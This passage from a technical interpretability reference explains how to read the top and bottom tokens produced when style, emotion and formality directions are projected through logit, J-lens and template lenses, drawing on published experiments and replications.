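A difference of means needs no further centring before it is projected onto the vocabulary, because the subtraction already removes whatever the two groups share. Projecting the mean activation on formal texts alone would produce a list of tokens that mostly reflects what all texts have in common.

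Some researchers also subtract the average row of W_U from every row. This shifts all raw scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking or the model's probabilities, but it does change the cosines. In the example, the cosine for "therefore" falls from 0.95 to 0.35, while the one for "wolf" stays at about 0.22.

The normalisation factor r(h) is the same for every token, so it can't change the ranking, but the gains can. Suppose the gain is 1 for the first number in the vector and 0.1 for the second. The vector Jv = (1, −0.3) then becomes (1, −0.03), which gives "wolf" a score of 0.61 and "therefore" 0.59. "Wolf" is narrowly ahead again because the later layers had lowered its score through the second number, which the gain shrinks. The model applies these gains, so a raw score should include them.

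**Word fragments.** A long or rare word appears in the list only in pieces. In examples from Gurnee and colleagues, "black" and "ext" appeared when a model was planning blackmail, and photosynthesis appeared as "phot". This could be a particular problem for formality, since formal words are often long. Many words begin with a fragment like "ext", so a reader can easily guess the one they hoped to find. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. It is safer to publish the list with its fragments and to check any guess with a template lens, or by steering the model and seeing which words it writes.

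It helps to read both ends of the list, because the lowest tokens may reveal more than the highest about the texts the researcher subtracted. If the lowest tokens for a formality direction are "gonna" and "yeah", the contrast set probably captured casual register, as intended. If they are "oven" and "recipe", the casual texts may have been about cooking.

Even a random direction produces a list of top tokens. Researchers can check whether the highest scores stand out by measuring the excess kurtosis of all the scores, which is near 0 for a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. For one sparse autoencoder feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 20.9, and the top tokens were forms of the word "limit". But a direction can have a clear function even when no tokens stand out. For a feature that responds to section headings in academic papers, the excess kurtosis was 0.3,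 and the top tokens had nothing to do with headings.

### Lenses for open models

Fitting a J-lens takes many backward passes through the model, but using the fitted lens takes little compute, and researchers have already published lenses for many open models. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced an online demonstration on the website Neuronpedia for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. They also offer lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The files are on the *jacobian lens* download page and work with Anthropic's code.

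*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 3 27B and several Qwen models. It has a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with more than 13,000 words and phrases, which may be the most convenient way to deal with fragments. Each J-lens comes from only 25 passages, but that is probably enough, because a lens from 10 passages outperformed the logit and tuned lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. The collection also offers a variant called the R-lens, which computes the Jacobian with modified rules and is meant to give cleaner lists in early layers. *jspace lenses* adds five more, including lenses for Gemma 4 models.

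It's less clear how well the J-lens works on small or old models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on GPT-2, even though the code passed two checks. One check, which is worth copying, sets J to the identity matrix. The J-lens should then give exactly the same scores as the logit lens, and the largest difference was zero.

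## What do the top tokens of a style or modality direction show?

The researcher has to interpret the list of tokens that a correct projection produces. This is usually easier for emotions than for formality or tense, whose names seldom appear in the texts.

### Emotion vectors with readable lists

Sofroniew and colleagues projected 12 of their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 onto the vocabulary with the logit lens. The table gives three of the five highest and three of the five lowest tokens for each:

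| Vector | Highest tokens | Lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | happ, excited, celeb | fucking, anger, silence |
| Inspired | inspired, creativity, passion | surveillance, repeated, paran |
| Loving | loving, treasure, ♥ | supposedly, presumably, allegedly |
| Proud | proud, pride, trium | worse, desperate, blamed |
| Calm | relax, leis, enjoyed | fucking, desperate, godd |
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, enjoying, amusing |
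| Angry | angry, rage, fucking | exciting, adventure, postpon |
| Guilty | guilty, shame, conscience | calm, interrupted, surprisingly |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excitement, excited, ! |
| Afraid | panic, terror, paran | enthusiasm, enjoyed, advent |
| Nervous | nervous, anxiety, trem | enjoyed, celebrating, proud |
| Surprised | shock, incred, 震 ("shake") | dignity, tonight, glad |

In eight of the 12 lists, the top tokens include the emotion word, a related form or a fragment of it. Most readers could still match the other four lists (calm, sad, afraid and surprised) to the right emotion. The model had instructions to keep the emotion words out of its stories, so "guilty" and "desperate" are probably not there just because the stories used them often, and the vectors seem to represent the concepts themselves.

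Other tests support this. For example, the researchers gave the model messages about taking a painkiller that differed only in the dose. The scores along the emotion vectors changed with the dose, which wouldn't happen if the vectors tracked only emotional vocabulary.

The lists also contain signs of style. "Fucking" is near the top for anger and at the bottom for happiness and calm. If it topped the list for a casual direction, it could therefore indicate casual register, anger or both. The lowest tokens for love include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which express doubt. This may be because the baseline averages over the other emotions, and some of their stories probably have distrustful characters. These words could also top the list for an uncertainty direction, and we couldn't tell from them whether the contrast set had captured hedging or suspicion.

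### Words that name a style and words that belong to it

The highest tokens for a style direction could be words that texts in the style use, words that name the style, or neither. The two kinds of words often differ, as in these invented examples:

| Attribute | Words that such texts use | Words that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | tears, lonely | sad, grief |
| Formality | regarding, therefore | formal, official |
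| Past tense | was, went | past |
| Speech transcripts (channel) | um, yeah | spoken, speech |
| Impossible events (modal status) | none in particular | impossible |

A direction that makes text more formal should favour words like "regarding". It would favour the word "formal" if it also contained the concept of formality in a form the model could use to talk about it. Modal status is different because a sentence about an impossible event needs no special words, so a direction for impossibility might favour the word "impossible" or have no readable top tokens.

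A formality direction can also favour formal words and still produce an unreadable list, because it may raise each word's score only slightly. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens whose scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the direction raises the scores of 500 formal words by 0.1 on average. The top 20 tokens then all score above about 0.365, but only about two of them are formal words, and the rest are there by chance.

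The effect is easy to detect by averaging the scores of a set of formal words chosen in advance, though someone who reads only the top of the list will probably miss it. The average score of the 500 formal words has a standard error of 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, so an average of 0.1 is about 22 standard errors above zero.

A topic confound is much easier to see. If the formal texts are mostly legal and the direction raises "plaintiff" by 0.5, that token will probably come first. But the top token can be a poor guide to the main effect of steering, because the formal words may change the writing more. Suppose that at some point in a text the formal words have a combined probability of 20% and "plaintiff" has 0.01%. Ignoring the random variation, steering with a strength of 5 raises the formal words to about 29% and "plaintiff" to only about 0.1%.

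### When the name of a property appears

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a property's name appears in J-lens lists when the model uses the property without having to name it. They gave the model a short passage after one of two questions. The first asked for the passage's next word, which the model can predict well only if it takes the property into account. The second asked the model to name the property. At each token of the passage, they checked whether the name was among the top ten J-lens tokens. Since the passage was the same both times, only the question could cause a difference.

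| Property | After the next-word question | After the naming question |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of the next word | "Adjective" and "adj" never appear | Related tokens appear at three positions |
| Tense | "Past" never appears | "Past" appears |
| Dialect, register, grammatical number, tone | The name appears at few or no positions | The name appears at several positions |

The predicted words fitted the property in every case. For instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". It used information about the dialect, although the dialect's name was mostly missing from the lists of top tokens.

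The evidence is six published examples, one for each property, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. The naming question alone may also have made the name appear. When Gurnee and colleagues mentioned a concept in a prompt but had the model copy an unrelated sentence, the concept usually appeared in the J-lens lists. A question about parts of speech might similarly make all the common answers appear. Checking how often "noun" appeared in the adjective passage would test this.

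A larger experiment tested line length, a feature of layout, using 11 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke the lines in about the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. Replacing the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65, but did not change where the model broke its lines.

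These experiments project activations for individual tokens, not style directions, so applying their results to a difference of means is an inference. A researcher usually computes a formality direction from activations recorded while the model reads formal and casual emails, which resembles the next-word condition. "Formal" may therefore not be among the direction's top tokens, even if the direction represents formality well. Asking the model about each email's formality beforehand might make the list more readable, but the direction would then partly represent the answer the model was about to give.

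### A property's signal without its name

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a style direction in an experiment on four imagined properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. For each property, they computed a difference of means between texts with and without it. They then removed the J-space part, which they estimated with 25 J-lens vectors, and used the remainder as a probe.

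The researchers tested the probe in two situations. In the first, the model read a text that lacked the property, with an instruction to imagine that it had it. For example, the model read a JavaScript function and had to imagine that the code was in Python. In the second, it read a text that really had the property, such as actual Python code. There were 24 texts for each property, and the changes are relative to the original texts without the instruction:

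| Situation | J-lens score of the property's name | Score on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined property | Typically rises by several standard deviations | Changes by no more than about one standard deviation |
| Real property | Rises for some properties but not for others | Rises by three to six standard deviations |

The probe score and the J-lens list differ most clearly on tense. A sentence written in the past tense raised the probe score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

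The researchers computed the probe from real examples, so its response to such examples isn't surprising. Its weak response to the instruction is more informative, because the instruction strongly affected the name. The part of the activations that distinguishes real past-tense text is apparently separate from the part that makes the word "past" available.

The researchers removed the J-space part before testing, so this experiment doesn't show which tokens a complete difference-of-means direction would favour. None of the four properties is a register, although tense and capitalisation are features of form. If formality behaves like these properties, a direction could separate formal from casual text very well and still have "formal" far down its list of tokens.

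The same design could help identify what a formality direction represents. A researcher could ask the model to imagine that a casual email is formal, then compare its score on the direction with that of a real formal email. If the casual email scores as high as the formal one, the direction probably tracks the idea of formality more than the wording.

### How much of a direction the list describes

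In the experiment from the previous section, the J-space part of a concept vector accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of its variance, but swapping it changed the model's top answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the items themselves succeeded in 88% of trials.

These shares refer to squared length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), and the rest has about 97%. The researchers scaled both parts to the same length before comparing them, which made the J-space part almost four times as strong, relative to the rest, as it is in the original vector. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much each part contributes to steering with the whole vector.

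Two further tests suggest that the J-space part matters for naming a concept. In one, the researchers swapped the rest of the vector while holding the concept's J-lens scores at their original values, and the swap's success rate fell from 5% to zero. The swap had apparently worked only because later layers used the rest of the vector to recreate the concept in J-space. In the other test, they told the model that someone might have put a thought into its activations and asked what it detected. The model reported the concept nearly as often when they added the J-space part as when they added the concept's J-lens vector. It seldom did so when they added the rest, even at several times the strength.

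Gurnee and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with directions more like the ones in this reference. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying China before answering a question about it. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the mean over all the concepts. A sum of 25 J-lens vectors explained roughly 10% to 15% of the variance of these directions. Swapping the part these vectors explained changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, or in 6% when they held the concept's J-space scores fixed.

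In all these tests, the model has to name a concept or reason with it. An experiment on the language of a passage suggests that writing in a style may work differently. The model read eight passages, and the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language at the tokens of the question. With "Spanish" replaced by "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all the tasks, so a vector with a readable name doesn't necessarily control the writing.

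If register works like this, steering along the J-lens vector for "formal" might change how the model describes a text without changing how formally it writes. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers changed only the activations at the question, so the model could still use the unchanged activations at the Spanish passage to continue it.

In another experiment, removing J-space content did change how the models wrote. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, over the first third of the layers where J-space has readable content, while asking three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness. The answers remained coherent but became mechanical and detached. Other activation changes of the same size had little effect. Descriptions of people in emotional situations, such as waiting for dreaded news, also began to resemble event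 logs. In a separate test with stories, the same removal greatly reduced the language of experience but only slightly lowered quality ratings.

So J-space can affect how a model writes as well as its explicit answers. However, the language of experience depends on words such as "feeling" and "thinking", which are easy to name and were common in the J-lens lists before the removal. J-space might matter less for formality, which depends more on grammar and the proportions of common words.

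### What a list can expose

Even when the top tokens don't identify the intended attribute, they can show something about where the direction came from. They can also be readable without showing much. For example, Xing and colleagues projected emotion vectors obtained from images in models that accept both images and text. The highest tokens generally described the right emotion, and the lowest often described opposite emotions.

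The researchers subtracted the mean over all six emotions within each collection of images. This largely removes whatever the images have in common, which might otherwise have put visual words such as "face" or "photo" among the image vectors' top tokens. To look for words about the modality itself, a researcher would have to project an image-minus-text direction instead.

Two directions can also have similar lists of top tokens without being similar themselves. Suppose the text and image vectors for an emotion, which had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, share one component of the same length and are otherwise perpendicular. That component would account for 15% to 31% of each vector's squared length, but it could still determine the top of both lists if the other components have no clear effect on the vocabulary.

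To see what else the image vectors represent, Xing and colleagues ranked images by their similarity to each vector. The top images mostly showed the matching emotion. They also revealed differences between two collections of face photographs: in one, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger than in the other. Ranking texts along a formality direction would be an equally simple way to check what it represents. If the highest-scoring texts are all contracts, the direction may represent legal content more than formality.

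Kialy and colleagues' informal-register features provide more direct evidence about style. They applied the unembedding matrix to the features shared by English, Hebrew and Russian. About half of the resulting token lists contained recognisably informal tokens, including "dudes", "vibes", "swag" and "dope", as well as swear words and intensifiers. The other half had no obvious interpretation. The researchers treat the lists only as a rough check.

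The features with unreadable token lists, about half of them, may still represent register. The features come from layers 9 and 20 of a 42-layer model, about 21% and 48% of the way through. The logit lens mostly failed at such depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A J-lens for the 42-layer model might make more of the lists readable, at least at layer 20.

The readable half of the top tokens leaves it partly unclear whether the features represent informality or enthusiasm. "Dope" and the intensifiers fit both, but "dudes" is better evidence for informality because it expresses no judgment.

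The lists were also biased towards English. Some features distinguished slang from literal uses only in Hebrew or Russian, yet their top tokens were often English. Kialy and colleagues attribute this to the unembedding matrix. English tokens may have rows with larger norms in that matrix, which would give them more extreme raw scores. Ranking the tokens by cosine similarity would test this.

The English lists were a poor guide to what steering would do in other languages. When the model completed a Russian sentence about a movie, informal steering produced Russian slang such as "krutym" ("awesome") and "bomba" ("a blast"), and few completions switched to English. The features evidently affect later layers differently depending on the language of the text, which a single list for each feature does not show.

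Top-token lists can be especially good at exposing a narrow topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after finetuning on a narrow set of texts. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the differences between the two versions' activations at each of the first five tokens. This gives a difference of means between two models on the same text. Wang and colleagues used a similar comparison to compute their formality direction.

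To interpret the differences, the researchers used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, then records which token the model is most likely to write next. It isn't a direct projection, because the model's own later layers process the vector. Patchscope gave these tokens for three of the models:

| Additional training | Some of the highest Patchscope tokens |
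|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | stocks, these, options, investments, high, should |
| False facts about baking cakes | Culinary, masterful, Korean words for "you", "art" and "science" |
| Number sequences that made the model prefer cats | cat, tiger, kitty |

The third example is striking because the training data consisted of numbers, with no words about cats. In the first example, the tokens show the topic of the advice but not its recklessness. Someone who saw only these tokens might conclude that the model was trained on ordinary financial texts. Contrasting reckless with careful advice on the same investments would be more likely to reveal the recklessness.

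Adding the difference back to the model's activations produced texts that resembled the training data in format as well as content. With the baking model, even a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced something like a baking manual. Format is close to register, so steered texts may show a style that a list of single tokens can't.

An automated investigator with the token lists and steered texts was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details. This improvement can't be attributed to the token lists alone, since the investigator also had the steered texts. Mixing unrelated text into the additional training mostly removed the traces, so the method may work less well on broader differences such as formality.

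For style directions, a list of top tokens is therefore more useful for finding confounds than for ruling them out. Even if no legal terms appear at the top of a formality list, the direction could still have a legal bias, either spread over too many tokens to stand out or in a part of the direction that doesn't affect individual words.

### Objections to relying on the lists

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Formal" usually does, but "lab report" doesn't, and an abstract style may slightly affect many tokens without strongly favouring any. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that some token lists make no sense to them. They don't know whether the cause is noise, the lack of a single-token name, or content they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

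Their template lens covers longer words, and they also propose an oracle lens that produces whole phrases. A trained model suggests phrases for an activation, and a second model converts each phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. A non-negative weighted sum of these vectors approximates the activation. With ten phrases, the sum explained on average 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, which were first rescaled to reduce the influence of the directions that vary most.

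Phrases could be more helpful for style because they can contain grammar. "We regret to inform" is recognisably formal, although none of its words is especially formal. But the oracle lens requires two additional trained models, and it was trained on activations from single positions, so it may not work on a difference of means, which needn't resemble any activation the model produces.

A more basic objection is that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so these directions control which concept the model names partly by design. The experiments on unstated intermediate concepts partly address this objection, because the model had to use the concept to reach a different answer. They don't address it for formality, where the relevant outcome is how the model writes.

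The main J-lens experiments also come from Anthropic and use its Claude models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Gurnee and colleagues have published their code and prompts so that others can repeat the experiments on open models, and researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced parts of the work on Qwen3.6-27B. On some of their prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which is better evidence that the model reaches the answer through that concept. The failed attempt on GPT-2 is another reason not to assume that the results hold for every model. These replications mostly concern factual questions and don't show whether the findings about register and tense hold in other models.

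### What tokens and steering together permit one to conclude

A direction can steer successfully without having readable top tokens, or the other way round. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues have readable tokens and steer successfully. Some of the function vectors described earlier steered well despite unreadable tokens, but readable tokens with poor steering were rare. Kialy and colleagues steered with an average of ten features, only about half of which had readable token lists, so they can't tell which half caused the change in formality. Steering with each half separately would be a simple test.

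In the table, a list counts as readable if someone who doesn't know the intended attribute can guess it from the tokens. Steering counts as working if the writing changes as intended, stays coherent and changes more than it does with random directions of the same length.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable tokens** | The direction contains something related to those words, and later layers respond to the direction. It may also contain topic or other confounds, and the readable part may not be what changes the style. | The direction is related to those words, but adding it at this layer and strength doesn't produce the style. It may contain the name or topic of the style without the information the model uses to write in it. Another layer or strength might still work. |
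| **Unreadable tokens** | The direction affects the style, perhaps through later layers or small changes to many tokens. The list provides no evidence for a name, so the name has to come from the contrast set and tests on new texts. | Neither result supports the claim that the direction represents the style. They don't rule it out either, because the lens, layer or strength may be wrong. A probe might still detect the style along this direction. |
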